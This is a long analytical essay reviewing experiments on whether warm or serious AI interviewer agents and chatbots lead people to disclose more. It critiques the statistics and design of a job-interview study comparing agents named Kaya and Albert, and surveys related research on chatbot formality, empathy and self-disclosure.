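The claim that applicants were more honest with Albert has even less support. The impression management scores hardly differed, and the scale may not measure dishonesty. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Uziel whose title links high scores to "interpersonally oriented self-control, not other deception".

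### Why controlling for trust is risky

Li and colleagues estimated Albert's advantage while holding constant how much applicants trusted the agent and how similar its personality seemed to their own. But applicants gave those ratings after the interview, so the agent may have influenced the ratings. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can bias the comparison, even when applicants are randomly assigned.

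Suppose 100 applicants meet Kaya, another 100 meet Albert, and neither agent affects how much people confide. Half of each group are open people, who always score 6 for confiding, and half are guarded people, who always score 4. The open people trust whichever agent they meet. None of the guarded people trust Kaya, but half of them trust Albert.

| Average confiding score | Kaya | Albert |
|---|---|---|
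| All applicants | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Applicants who trusted the agent | 6.0 (50 open) | 5.3 (50 open, 25 guarded) |
| Applicants who did not | 4.0 (50 guarded) | 4.0 (25 guarded) |

The overall averages correctly show no difference. Among applicants who trusted their agent, however, Kaya seems to do better, because Albert won the trust of some guarded people who lower his average. A model that holds trust constant would therefore wrongly show Kaya ahead. If the people who trust easily were the guarded ones instead, it would wrongly show Albert ahead.

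Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction. They also found that 35 of the 75 articles with experiments they checked in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected participants based on, something the treatment could have affected.

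In the job interviews, adjusting for trust may have hidden some of Albert's advantage rather than created it. Li and colleagues write that applicants who trusted their agent more also confided more, a pattern similar to the one in the table. But applicants rated their trust after deciding what to share, and someone who has just sent a risky opinion to an employer may want to believe the agent was trustworthy. The trust ratings would then partly reflect how much applicants disclosed, which is the outcome. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes the extreme case, in which a researcher adjusts for the outcome and finds no effect even when there is one.

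The adjustment also seems to have left out some applicants. A model with four factors and 302 residual degrees of freedom normally uses 307 people, so about nine of the 316 applicants are missing, probably because they skipped a question in the final survey. Their absence is unlikely to matter much. Comparing the unadjusted average scores would avoid both problems, but Li and colleagues don't report those averages.

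### Could the result be chance?

Li and colleagues report that chance alone would produce differences as large as theirs less than 2% of the time for confiding and less than 4% of the time for listening. Recalculating these probabilities from the F values gives about 2.1% and 4.3%. The discrepancies are tiny, but neither result is far below the conventional limit of 5%.

The researchers also tested three outcomes: confiding, listening and impression management. Someone who runs three independent tests has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³), even if the agents make no difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by the number of tests:

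| Outcome | Probability from the F value | Corrected for three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to confide | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| Willingness to listen | 0.043 | 0.129 |

Neither corrected probability is below 0.05. This correction is rather strict for outcomes that overlap, as confiding and listening do here. One could also argue for correcting only across the two measures of confiding, which would give the confiding score a corrected probability of 0.042, just under the limit. Because the result depends on this choice, it is suggestive at best.

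### Missing applicants and the researchers' interests

Li and colleagues write that they invited half of the applicants to talk to Kaya and half to talk to Albert, but they don't say whether they assigned people at random. The groups do look random, since almost the same number finished with each agent (157 and 159) and the share of men was similar (83% and 79%).

More than half of the 800 applicants never started the interview. If the invitations didn't reveal which agent would conduct it, their absence can't have been a reaction to Kaya or Albert, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. It does limit how widely the result applies, since applicants who ignore an interview invitation may differ from those who accept.

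The 59 people who started and gave up are more of a concern because the agent may have put them off. Coppock (2019) describes a similar problem in an experiment where election officials received questions from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the questions from people with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. A researcher who compares how friendly the replies were is comparing two different sets of officials, since some who would have written a curt reply may not have replied at all.

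The paper doesn't report how many people quit each interview, but if equal numbers started, about 30 quit each. If everyone who quit Albert's interview was a guarded person who would have stayed with Kaya, such people would make up about a fifth of those who finished with Kaya. To explain Albert's whole lead, they would have to score about 2.4 points below everyone else, when the typical spread of scores was only about 1.7. Dropouts might have inflated Albert's lead, but they probably don't explain all of it.

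The researchers' ties to Juji are another reason for caution. The paper's lead author did the work there as a summer intern, and a firm that sells agents with personalities benefits from evidence that personality matters, whichever personality does better. Still, the researchers had predicted that applicants would confide more in Kaya and reported the opposite, which is some reassurance that they weren't just looking for the result they wanted. *Trusting Virtual Agents* isn't an independent check because some of the same people wrote it.

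### Was it Albert's gender?

Li and colleagues found no significant difference overall in how much male and female applicants confided. This result does not show whether applicants responded to the agent's gender.

*The Effects of Virtual Agents' Characteristics on User Impressions and Language Use* looks at gender in the same 316 interviews. Applicants tended to find an agent of their own gender more trustworthy, and an agent of the other gender more extroverted and personable. The authenticity of applicants' language also varied with the agent they met. However, the gender mix of the applicants who met each agent casts doubt on the apparent conclusion that matching genders builds trust.

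| | Kaya | Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 130 (different gender) | 125 (same gender) |
| Women | 27 (same gender) | 33 (different gender) |

Because most applicants were men, 125 of the 152 people who met an agent of their own gender met Albert, and 130 of the 163 who met an agent of the other gender met Kaya. People may have trusted an agent of their own gender more mostly because that agent was usually Albert, whom they trusted a little more. Agents of the other gender may have seemed more extroverted and personable just because of how the designers wrote Kaya.

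The women's results could help separate the two explanations. If matching matters, they should trust Kaya more, and if Albert's manner matters, they should trust Albert more. But there were only 60 women, too few to detect effects as small as those in this experiment. Even a clear difference between men and women wouldn't fully isolate the effect of gender. Wells and Windschitl point out that men and women may also respond differently to a character's individual quirks.

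### Studies that vary gender and manner separately

Researchers have since built agents in which gender and manner don't always go together. In *Interpersonal Perception and Emotional Effects of Automated Chatbots* (Roehrick, 2019), people found responsive chatbots kinder and more trustworthy than interrogative ones, while the chatbot's gender had no overall effect. This suggests that manner can matter by itself, but it hardly favours Albert, whose demands and terse replies seem closer to interrogation.

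People may also react differently to the same manner in male and female agents. Wessler et al. (2022) had people rate virtual coaches that used large or small gestures. Large gestures made a coach seem more dominant, and people liked dominant female coaches less than dominant male ones. They also rated female coaches as less competent overall, although they didn't offer to pay the dominant ones less. If job applicants react similarly, they might like an assertive female agent with Albert's script less than Albert. That wouldn't necessarily mean they would confide less in her, since applicants slightly preferred Kaya but confided more in Albert.

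Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, cloned the voices of an introverted man, an extroverted man, an introverted woman and an extroverted woman, and had all four read the same article about burnout. Each of the 388 participants heard either the two male voices or the two female ones. Participants could tell the introverted woman from the extroverted woman but rated the two men almost the same, even though the men had placed themselves at the very bottom and very top of the extraversion scale and the women had given less extreme self-ratings.

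So a design that conveys a personality through a female agent may fail to convey it through a male one. However, Hackney and colleagues used only one voice for each combination of gender and personality, and they note that the introverted man had a southern US accent, which may have made him sound more outgoing. His accent alone could account for the apparent difference between male and female voices. A study needs more than one voice per combination to separate the effect of gender from the quirks of a single speaker.

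In *Interacting with a Chatbot-Based Advising System*, Kuhail, Thomas and colleagues (2022) kept the chatbot's job the same and gave it three personalities: agreeable, conscientious and extroverted. Psychology experts checked each version. The students' gender did not significantly affect how they saw the chatbots, but with only 43 students, the study could have missed a small or medium effect.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

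A better experiment would use 12 characters, six men and six women, each with a name and a picture with a neutral expression. Every character would have a warm, a serious and a neutral version. Some applicants would meet a warm Maria and others a serious Maria, so her name and face couldn't explain any difference between the two groups. Regal, Uhl and colleagues (2022) did something similar with gender when they designed a male and a female character for a training exercise and gave both the same conversation.

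The neutral version is essential because nobody can tell from the original experiment whether Albert encouraged applicants or Kaya put them off. Each style would also need scripts by several writers, since one writer's idea of seriousness may be unusually appealing. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes a procedure called Mix-and-Match for systematically choosing varied examples.

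Using varied stimuli has drawbacks. In *LinkedOut* (2025), Simonsohn praises a field experiment that compared how people on LinkedIn responded to requests from Black and white men, but criticises the lack of diversity in its stimuli. Evsyukova, Mill and Rusche (2025), who ran it, replied that they agreed variety was valuable but had faced trade-offs in working with pictures. Using more faces also makes it more likely that one will look older, richer or friendlier than intended, so researchers would have to test the pictures on other people first.

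Further versions would each make one change to the neutral agent. One would add small talk, another empathy and a third reassurance, while others would turn its suggestions into demands or make its politeness more distant. Language models can write such versions quickly, but Cho and colleagues found that asking for one style tends to change others too, so someone would have to check the wording. Every version should word the request to share something with the manager identically.

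The researchers would assign applicants at random, report how many quit each version and compare plain averages. They would separately score what applicants told the agent, what they let the manager see and whether they accepted the agent's suggestions. Applicants could answer questions about their own personality before the interview, so that the agent couldn't influence their answers. But Blackwell et al. note that asking these questions first may influence how people react to the treatment. Asking several days earlier might weaken that influence but wouldn't reliably remove it, since some studies have found that such effects can last for weeks.

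An 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 requires about 400 applicants per version, or 3,200 for the three main versions and five single changes. A single change probably has a smaller effect, and the same chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1 would require about 1,600 applicants per version, or nearly 13,000 in all. A study of that size is feasible, since *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports randomly assigning 70,000 real applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them.

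If the serious versions did best for most of the male agents and most of the female agents, personality would be the likely explanation. If only the serious male agents did well, Albert's gender probably helped. If the neutral agent did worse once it began to make small talk, a designer could keep Kaya's warmth and cut only the chat about films.

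## Does the better style depend on the setting and on what is at stake?

The better style probably depends on the setting and the stakes, but researchers know more about which style people prefer in a given setting than about which one leads them to disclose more. For example, people find formal language more suitable when a chatbot asks for their medical history, but they don't say they would be more willing to share it.

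Li and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether people would behave the same way in a routine patient interview or a customer survey as they did in the experiment.

High stakes can mean that the information is private or that the listener can use it against the speaker. An applicant's opinion of office meetings isn't very private, but a hiring manager could reject him for it. Someone who tells a researcher's chatbot about an illness reveals something much more private but has less to fear from the person reading it.

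### Kaya and Albert in other settings

The follow-up, *Trusting Virtual Agents*, covers four real-world deployments of the two interviewers. Of the 1,280 users, 674 were not applying for jobs, and the researchers do not claim that the serious agent had an advantage with this group. They found that the context of the interview influenced how people saw the agents and how much they confided in and listened to them.

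This is only weak evidence that a serious manner helps when people have a lot to lose. Job applicants differ from other users in many ways besides the stakes. They want to impress someone, expect a formal occasion, and have a strong reason to finish the interview. Any of these could make Albert's manner more effective.

Chance could also make an advantage significant in one setting and not in another, even if it is the same size in both. Suppose that Albert's true advantage is *d* = 0.27 among job applicants, as in the first experiment, and zero among other users. If half of each group used each agent, an analysis of all 1,280 users would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant difference between applicants and the rest. A comparison between two single deployments would usually have a much lower chance.

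In the first experiment, applicants whose writing suggested that they were emotional, worried and vulnerable confided less in Kaya, while no personality trait predicted how much people confided in Albert. Stakes might help explain this, since anxious people may feel that they have more to lose, and a reserved interviewer may unsettle them less than a chatty one. However, Li and colleagues tested seven groups of traits for each agent, and 14 independent tests would produce at least one significant link by chance about half the time. This link was only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

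### Formal and casual chatbots

Cox and Ooi (2022), in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?*, tested a narrower difference than the one between Kaya and Albert. They gave a chatbot either casual or formal wording and kept its picture, its politeness and the order of the conversation the same. They measured formality with a formula from linguistics, which uses the percentage of words of each type:

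formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The invented question "Hey, can you tell me what you earn?" scores (0 − 100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 0, because all eight words are pronouns, verbs or interjections. In "Please enter the amount of your annual income", five of the eight words count as formal, so the score is (62.5 − 37.5 + 100) ÷ 2 = 62.5. Longer texts have less extreme scores, about 36 for English phone conversations and about 61 for informational writing.

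The formula counts pronouns as casual because a listener has to work out from context what a word like "it" refers to, while a noun names the thing directly. A text that scores as formal is therefore mainly an explicit one. The formula doesn't measure slang, punctuation or emotion, so a very friendly chatbot could still get a high formality score. This means the two studies test one part of a serious style.

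The first is the life-insurance study already mentioned. In it, 187 Americans each read a screenshot of a conversation that ended with the chatbot asking for the customer's income, credit score or medical history. They imagined being the customer and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. Each cell below lists the average for the casual version first.

| The chatbot asked for | Likely to disclose | Competent | Appropriate tone |
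|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.03 / 5.34 | 5.40 / 5.55 | 5.60 / 5.69 |
| Credit score | 4.41 / 4.35 | 5.47 / 5.18 | 5.53 / 5.23 |
| Medical history | 3.51 / 3.48 | 4.56 / 5.40 | 4.26 / 5.72 |

Formality made a clear difference only when the chatbot asked for medical history. Participants then found the formal version's tone much more appropriate (*d* of about 1.1) and the chatbot more competent (*d* of about 0.7). The competence result is less certain than it looks. Cox reports *p* < 0.0001, but the means and standard deviations imply a value closer to 0.01 if participants were divided evenly among the six versions, with about 31 in each.

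Style made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to disclose information. The type of information requested mattered far more, as the average rating fell from 5.21 for income to 3.50 for medical history. With 95 people in the casual group and 92 in the formal one, the study was likely to detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or larger, so it could easily have missed one as small as Albert's.

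The second is the flossing study, which recorded what people wrote. The chatbot asked its 156 participants how often they flossed, what stopped them, and what could help them floss every day. The questions were worded identically in the casual and formal versions, which differed only in the text leading up to them. The casual version scored 40.5 for formality and the formal version 47.5, a gap a little over a quarter as large as the one between a phone conversation and informational writing.

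Two researchers, who didn't know which version each person had used, graded the answers from 0 to 2. "I forget to do it regularly" got 1 point because it mentions an obstacle but gives little detail that an adviser could use. A parent who couldn't find the floss after hiding it from a child got 2. The researchers left out the 44 people who already flossed daily, since most of them had no obstacle to describe.

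Among the other 112, people who talked to the formal chatbot described their obstacles more specifically (χ² = 6.61, *p* = 0.037) and suggested more practical remedies (χ² = 6.49, *p* = 0.039). Most of the difference came from fewer useless answers. Both links between style and quality were modest, at about 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Correcting for two tests would double the *p*-values to 0.073 and 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting only the answers on which both graders initially agreed gives stronger results (*p* = 0.006 and 0.002), but leaves out 14 descriptions of obstacles and 28 remedies, presumably the hardest to grade.

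People can give better answers without disclosing anything more personal. The parent who hid the floss revealed nothing intimate but gave the kind of detail a dentist or doctor often needs. The two groups also wrote almost the same amount, averaging 19.7 words with the casual chatbot and 19.8 with the formal one.

A serious style may help even when the stakes are low. Cox and Ooi chose flossing as a topic partly because it raises few privacy concerns, and the formal chatbot still got better answers.

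### Does a serious manner suit a serious task?

One reason a serious agent might do better in job interviews is that people may cooperate more with an agent whose manner suits the task. Li and colleagues took this idea, known as task fit, partly from Powers, Kiesler and Goetz (2003), who studied robots with serious and playful manners. People expected a serious robot for a serious task, and this affected how willing they were to follow its instructions.

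Following instructions is closer to what Li and colleagues' listening score measures than to confiding. The fit between an agent's manner and its task could therefore explain why applicants accepted more of Albert's suggestions. It could also explain part of why they confided in him more, since the listening and confiding scores overlap. It is less clear why a manner that suits the task would lead people to admit a fault.

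Recent work confirms that people want different manners from a chatbot for different tasks. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people could adjust a chatbot's personality while using it for information, emotional support and appraisal (feedback that helps people judge their own situation). Their expectations varied with the task, in line with the roles they saw the chatbot playing, such as helper, guide or assistant. But someone may choose a gentle chatbot for emotional support because it is more pleasant, and still not disclose more to it.

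In the life-insurance study, a poorly suited style seems to have hurt more than a well-suited one helped. Participants rated the formal chatbot's tone between 5.2 and 5.7 regardless of what information it asked for. The casual chatbot scored about as well when it asked about income and credit score, but only 4.3 when it asked about medical history. In twelve comments, participants called the casual chatbot unprofessional, while no one said this of the formal one. One participant commented, "Friendly is fine if I'm buying clothes but not when discussing finances." Cox explains these ratings with expectancy violations theory, which holds that people react to whether a conversation partner behaves as they expected.

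That participant had seen the chatbot ask about income, where the average ratings showed no clear preference for formality. Cox and Ooi chose credit scores as a highly sensitive request, and an earlier survey had found Americans about as willing to disclose a credit rating as a medical history. Yet when the chatbots asked for a credit score, participants rated the formal one's tone slightly lower than the casual one's. So people may want formality for health questions in particular, or only for the requests that make them most uncomfortable. The study didn't include a harmless health question, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

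Even in health, a formal style doesn't always suit users. Cox mentions an HIV counselling chatbot that users criticised as too formal and unlike the way people normally write in chat apps. HIV is at least as sensitive as most of what a life insurer asks about, so sensitivity can't be the only thing that shapes users' expectations.

Task fit also does not explain the better answers about flossing. People rated the tone of the two chatbots as about equally appropriate (5.70 for casual and 5.67 for formal), but wrote more useful replies to the formal one. The life-insurance study found a large difference in fit but none in willingness to disclose.

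### Does a serious agent impose less?

A second explanation comes from the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They start from the idea that everybody wants to be liked and also wants to be left alone. A personal question threatens the wish to be left alone, and the answer may threaten the wish to be liked. The weight of that threat is the sum of three things:

weight = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

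A speaker should take more care when the threat is greater. Suppose a clinic's agent has to ask how much a patient drinks. With positive politeness, it might write, "We all enjoy a glass of wine! How much do you get through?" With negative politeness, it might write, "If you don't mind my asking, roughly how much alcohol do you drink in a week?" The cheerful version implies a friendship that the patient may not want, while the reserved one leaves the patient free to refuse.

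That freedom could work either way. A patient who feels less pressure may answer more openly, or may take the chance to say nothing.

The interviews with Kaya and Albert are a poor test of this explanation because Li and colleagues gave Albert both negative politeness and "assertions and demands". In Brown and Levinson's scheme, a bare demand is about the least polite way to ask for something, so Albert's demands should have reduced any comfort that his distance gave applicants.

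The formula suggests why demands might be tolerable in a job interview. Interviewers have power over applicants, so people are used to them asking directly. A shop asking for feedback has less power, because the customer can close the window. An agent with Albert's manner might therefore do worse in a customer survey than it did in recruitment, even if its questions were harmless.

In the life-insurance study, the casual and formal chatbots used the same politeness strategies, so differences in strategy can't explain the results. Readers still described the formal version as polite 21 times and the casual one five times. Formal grammar seems to be enough to make a chatbot seem respectful. That impression did not make people more willing to disclose, which counts against the politeness explanation, at least for imagined conversations.

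A cleaner test would change the distance between the user and the agent without making the agent colder. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) took this approach in *The Impact of a Chatbot’s Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varying how a chatbot described its relationship with the user, particularly how long it would last. Describing the relationship as brief can make even a friendly chatbot feel like a passing stranger.

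### Does a serious agent seem more competent?

People might also confide in a serious agent because they expect it to respond competently. Patients tell doctors embarrassing things partly because doctors can help.

The job interviews provide little support for this. Applicants found Kaya and Albert about equally helpful (3.63 and 3.61 out of 5) and about equally insightful (3.49 and 3.58). Albert scored slightly higher on trust, but the trust score covered more than competence, so it doesn't show that applicants thought he was more competent.

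Cox and Ooi's results are harder to reconcile with the competence explanation. In the life-insurance study, formal language made the chatbot that asked for medical history seem considerably more competent, but people were no more willing to answer its questions. In the flossing study, the two chatbots seemed about equally competent (4.61 for casual and 4.57 for formal), but people gave the formal one better answers.

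People may worry more about where their medical history will end up than about whether the chatbot understands medicine. One participant found the formal chatbot patient and warm, but added, "I would still feel uncomfortable sharing my medical information online". Across the study, people with stronger privacy concerns were less likely to say they would disclose, while the chatbot's style made no difference. A designer who wants honest answers about health might therefore achieve more by deleting the transcripts, and telling users so, than by changing the chatbot's style.

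### Did people just copy the chatbot?

Cox suggests a simpler reason for the better answers about flossing: people imitate the way others talk to them. The formal chatbot used more explicit language, so people may have replied more explicitly. They may also have matched the effort they thought had gone into its messages.

Of the explanations so far, imitation fits the flossing study best, because it doesn't require the chatbots to differ in perceived competence or suitability, and they didn't. It also suggests that a chatbot can be warm without getting worse answers. The casual chatbot did seem warmer (5.31 against 4.71, a *d* of about 0.4), but its vagueness, rather than its warmth, may have lowered the quality of the answers. A friendly chatbot that writes "the last time you skipped flossing" instead of "when that happens" might get both high warmth ratings and specific answers.

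Imitation can't explain Albert's lead as easily. His replies were often as short as "Understood", which should have encouraged applicants to be terse, and the confiding score was based on what people chose to share, not how they wrote. Seriousness may therefore have helped for different reasons in the job interviews and the flossing study, which would make it risky to treat the two results as evidence for a single rule about high-stakes conversations.

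### What human interviewers can teach

Survey organisations have debated for decades whether interviewers should be friendly or keep a professional distance. Supporters of friendliness argue that people make more effort for someone they like and feel safer with them. But people also want to be liked, which is the case for distance, so a respondent who has just had a pleasant chat may be more reluctant to mention a criminal record than one who has only answered questions.

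In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that rapport is crucial for getting people to disclose as much as possible in in-depth interviews with open questions, citing a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues. They place less emphasis on rapport in surveys with fixed answers, where the interviewer mainly has to read the questions correctly and record the replies.

The research on human interviewers that Li and colleagues used to design Kaya and Albert doesn't settle the debate. One of their main sources, a 2013 study by Jäckle and colleagues of face-to-face surveys, is about whether people agree to take part when an interviewer asks. An interviewer who is good at persuading strangers to take part isn't necessarily good at getting them to admit things about themselves during the interview.

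Kaya and Albert don't correspond exactly to the two sides of this debate, because Albert also began with questions intended to build rapport. The experiment therefore compared a lot of rapport-building with a moderate amount, and its result is compatible with the view that some rapport is essential. A human interviewer can also chat at the start and become more neutral before a delicate question, whereas Kaya stayed cheerful throughout.

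Lessons from human interviewers may not apply to software for another reason. Part of the case for distance is that people don't want to disappoint someone they like, and they may care less about disappointing a program. If so, warmth should do less harm in an agent than in a person. But Rhim and colleagues (2022), cited by Tirumala and colleagues, found that more conversational survey chatbots got people to disclose more and also to give answers that made them look slightly better. We would expect both effects if people did care what the chatbot thought of them.

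Software may also be worse at building rapport. The voice interviewers that Tirumala and colleagues reviewed turned speech into text before a language model processed it, which removed the speaker's tone of voice. If someone close to tears says "I'm fine," the transcript records only the words, and a cheerful reply could do more damage than a neutral one. Live transcription also got about 11% of words wrong on average, so the software may respond to something the person never said, and warmth is unlikely to help then.

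### What researchers have yet to test

Kaya, Albert and the flossing chatbot all followed scripts. An agent built on a current language model can respond to what someone has just disclosed, so a warm or serious style can help or go wrong at many more points in a conversation. None of the experiments above compared warm and serious language models when users had something real to lose.

Such a test would be easiest in recruitment, because an employer already running thousands of AI interviews could assign applicants to a warm or a serious version at little extra cost. In the large hiring experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, applicants who spoke to an AI voice agent were 18% more likely to start the job than those who spoke to a human recruiter, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. About 60% of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI interviews to be of lower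 quality.

Other settings combine privacy and power in different ways, and results from recruitment may not apply to them:

| Setting | How private are the answers? | What can the listener do? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer survey | Usually not very | Very little |
| Routine patient interview | Often very | Help, and keep a record |
| Claim for disability benefits | Often very | Refuse the claim |
| Report of misconduct at work | Varies | Investigate, or tell the wrong person |

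To find out whether stakes themselves matter, researchers would have to vary only the stakes. They could ask everyone the same questions about their health, truthfully telling half that only a research team will read the answers and the other half that their own doctor will. Half of each group would talk to a warm agent and the rest to a serious one. If seriousness had an effect of *d* = 0.27 with the doctor and none with the research team, the study would need about 1,720 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is four times as many as a study of the doctor's patients alone would need, because the researchers would be comparing two uncertain effects.

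Many real conversations also move between settings. An insurer's chatbot may discuss someone's holiday plans and then ask about their heart condition, so one style will probably suit one part of the conversation better than the other. Cox warns that a sudden change of style could be jarring, and suggests passing the user to what appears to be a different chatbot for the sensitive part.

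## Do people disclose more to a warm or empathetic agent in other experiments?

Warm agents usually make people feel closer to them, but there is much less evidence that people disclose more to them. Some researchers measured only how people felt after a conversation. Others measured disclosure by counting words, asking people how intimate they had been, or having a language model grade the conversation, and their results differ.

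Most of the newer agents run on language models rather than scripts, but their users had much less to lose than a job applicant does.

### Do people feel closer to a warm agent?

In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) compared three versions of a language-model chatbot. A relational version was warm and empathetic, a non-relational version kept to facts and avoided emotional language, and a third used the model's default style. Each of the 163 participants chatted with one version for eight minutes about anything they liked.

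People felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the factual or default version, and they found it more empathetic and human-like. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that it also gave them a stronger sense of belonging, and that the default version scored about the same as the factual one. The default version provides the neutral comparison that the job-interview experiment lacked. Compared with it, warmth raised the ratings, while a factual manner hardly lowered them.

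Telari and colleagues attribute the relational style's appeal to perceived responsiveness, the feeling that the other party understands, validates and cares about you. If someone types, "I failed my driving test again," a factual chatbot might reply, "You can book another test online," while a relational one might write, "Again? After all that practice, that must hurt." The user has disclosed the same thing to both, but will probably feel better understood by the second.

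People can get this feeling from software even when they know it is software. In Folk, Yu and Dunn's *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and who responded either supportively or less supportively. The response style affected how they felt afterwards, but the partner's supposed identity did not. In a further experiment with 201 people, a supportive conversation with ChatGPT gave participants more social connection than one with a less supportive human. Folk's 2021 thesis, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?*, probably covers some of the same experiments and reports that a highly responsive chatbot also left people in a better mood.

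A supportive chatbot may still offer less than an ordinary conversation with a person. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes later research with first-year university students, with Dunn as senior author. One of the researchers suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers them no chance to give it.

The experiments by Folk and colleagues can't show whether support makes people more open, because participants were asked to share something. Good news is also easy to share, and someone who would happily tell a chatbot about a promotion might not mention a formal warning at work.

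### How do personal questions lead to closeness?

Telari and colleagues' second experiment looked at disclosure. The chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or deeper ones adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, an exercise psychologists use to build closeness between strangers. It responded in either the relational or the non-relational style, which made four combinations.

The deeper questions increased closeness indirectly, in three steps:

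1. People who got deeper questions disclosed more.
2. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, perhaps because they had given it more to respond to.
3. People who found the chatbot more responsive felt closer to it.

Researchers call this kind of analysis a mediation analysis. It estimates the strength of each step and multiplies the three estimates:

indirect effect = (effect of depth on disclosure) × (link from disclosure to responsiveness) × (link from responsiveness to closeness)

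A large increase in disclosure may produce only a modest increase in closeness. As an invented example, suppose deeper questions raise disclosure by 1 point on a seven-point scale, each extra point of disclosure goes with 0.5 points more responsiveness, and each extra point of responsiveness goes with 0.6 points more closeness. Deeper questions would then raise closeness by 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points through disclosure and responsiveness.

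The evidence for the first step is strong because the researchers decided who got the deeper questions. It is also the least surprising step, since people usually reveal more when answering a question about a painful memory than one about the weather.

The other two steps are less certain. Nobody can randomly assign people to disclose a certain amount or to feel understood, so the evidence for these links comes from differences between participants. Sociable people may both disclose more and judge a chatbot more generously. People who already feel understood may also give fuller answers to the next question, which would reverse the order. Mediation analysis has much the same weakness as Li and colleagues' decision to hold trust constant.

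A warm style can affect this chain at the second step, because a caring reply makes the chatbot seem more responsive. This increases closeness even if the user reveals nothing more, so closeness is a poor measure of disclosure.

How close people feel to a chatbot may depend on how much it discloses about itself, as well as on its questions and replies. Kleinert et al. (2026) report this link between self-disclosure and closeness in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, which used a text version of the Fast Friends procedure.

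### Does warmth itself increase disclosure?

Telari and colleagues attribute the increase in disclosure to the deeper questions and report no such effect from the relational style. This is weak evidence that style makes no difference, because if half of the 158 participants experienced each style, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as Albert's estimated advantage (*d* = 0.27).

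The chatbot also chose the questions, which limited how much its style could affect disclosure, since a question largely determines how personal the answer will be. A warm reply might matter more when users choose their own topics, because it could encourage someone who has mentioned a quarrel to explain what it was about.

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment by researchers at Tilburg University, 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot. The partner, whether human or chatbot, showed either high or low empathy. Participants then rated how intimate their own disclosures had been.

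Whether the partner was a chatbot or a human made no difference to these ratings. People feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these two reactions may have cancelled each other out. For example, someone with an embarrassing habit might prefer to tell the chatbot, while someone who needs advice might prefer a person.

Empathy does not seem to have had a direct effect either, since *Digital Confessions* identifies perceived anonymity as the only variable that directly affected intimacy. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect of empathy (*d* = 0.5), but had only about a 63% chance of detecting a smaller one (*d* = 0.27).

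Self-ratings could also have hidden an effect. An admission may feel less exposing after a kind reply, so people who received one might rate the same admission as less intimate than people who did not.

The finding about anonymity fits the role privacy concerns played in the life-insurance study. But the researchers measured how anonymous people felt, and people who had just revealed something intimate may have wanted to believe that nobody could identify them. An experiment that truthfully promised anonymity to only half its participants would be more convincing.

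In the study by Rhim and colleagues described earlier, people disclosed more to a more conversational survey chatbot. However, a conversational chatbot may differ from an ordinary one in more than warmth, for instance by acknowledging answers before moving on.

### Why is word count a poor measure of disclosure?

People may prefer one chatbot and write more to another. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) had 34 people track their stress with three scripted chatbots, using each for four days. On the first three days, the chatbot asked seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had had an argument since the day before. Anyone who answered yes then described what had happened.

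The extraverted chatbot sent long, enthusiastic messages with emojis and spellings such as "perfecttt". The introverted one was brief and formal, and used words such as "transpire". The average one was polite but showed no emotion and said nothing personal about itself.

| Chatbot | People who liked it best | Perceived extraversion (1 to 5) | Words per stressful event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 21 | 4.01 | 44.9 |
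| Average | 7 | 3.41 | 36.3 |
| Introverted | 6 | 3.32 | 52.4 |

Participants who preferred the extraverted chatbot mostly praised its friendliness. One wrote that it "feels more like a friendship with someone who checks in on you". Others found the same manner annoying or "over-friendly".

People wrote about 16 more words per event to the introverted chatbot than to the plain, impersonal "average" one (*p* = 0.002). They also wrote more to the extraverted chatbot than to the average one, but that difference was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.093). The statistical model did not compare the introverted and extraverted chatbots with each other. They differed by 7.6 words, which would probably not be significant if the margin of error were similar to that of the other comparisons. So the study does not show that the introverted chatbot got longer answers than an extraverted one would.

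Even a reliable difference in length would not show that people had revealed more. Suppose one person writes, "My colleague and I disagreed about who should order the new printer cartridges, because she did it last month and the month before that." Another writes, "I think my marriage is over." The second answer is far more intimate, though it is only a quarter as long.

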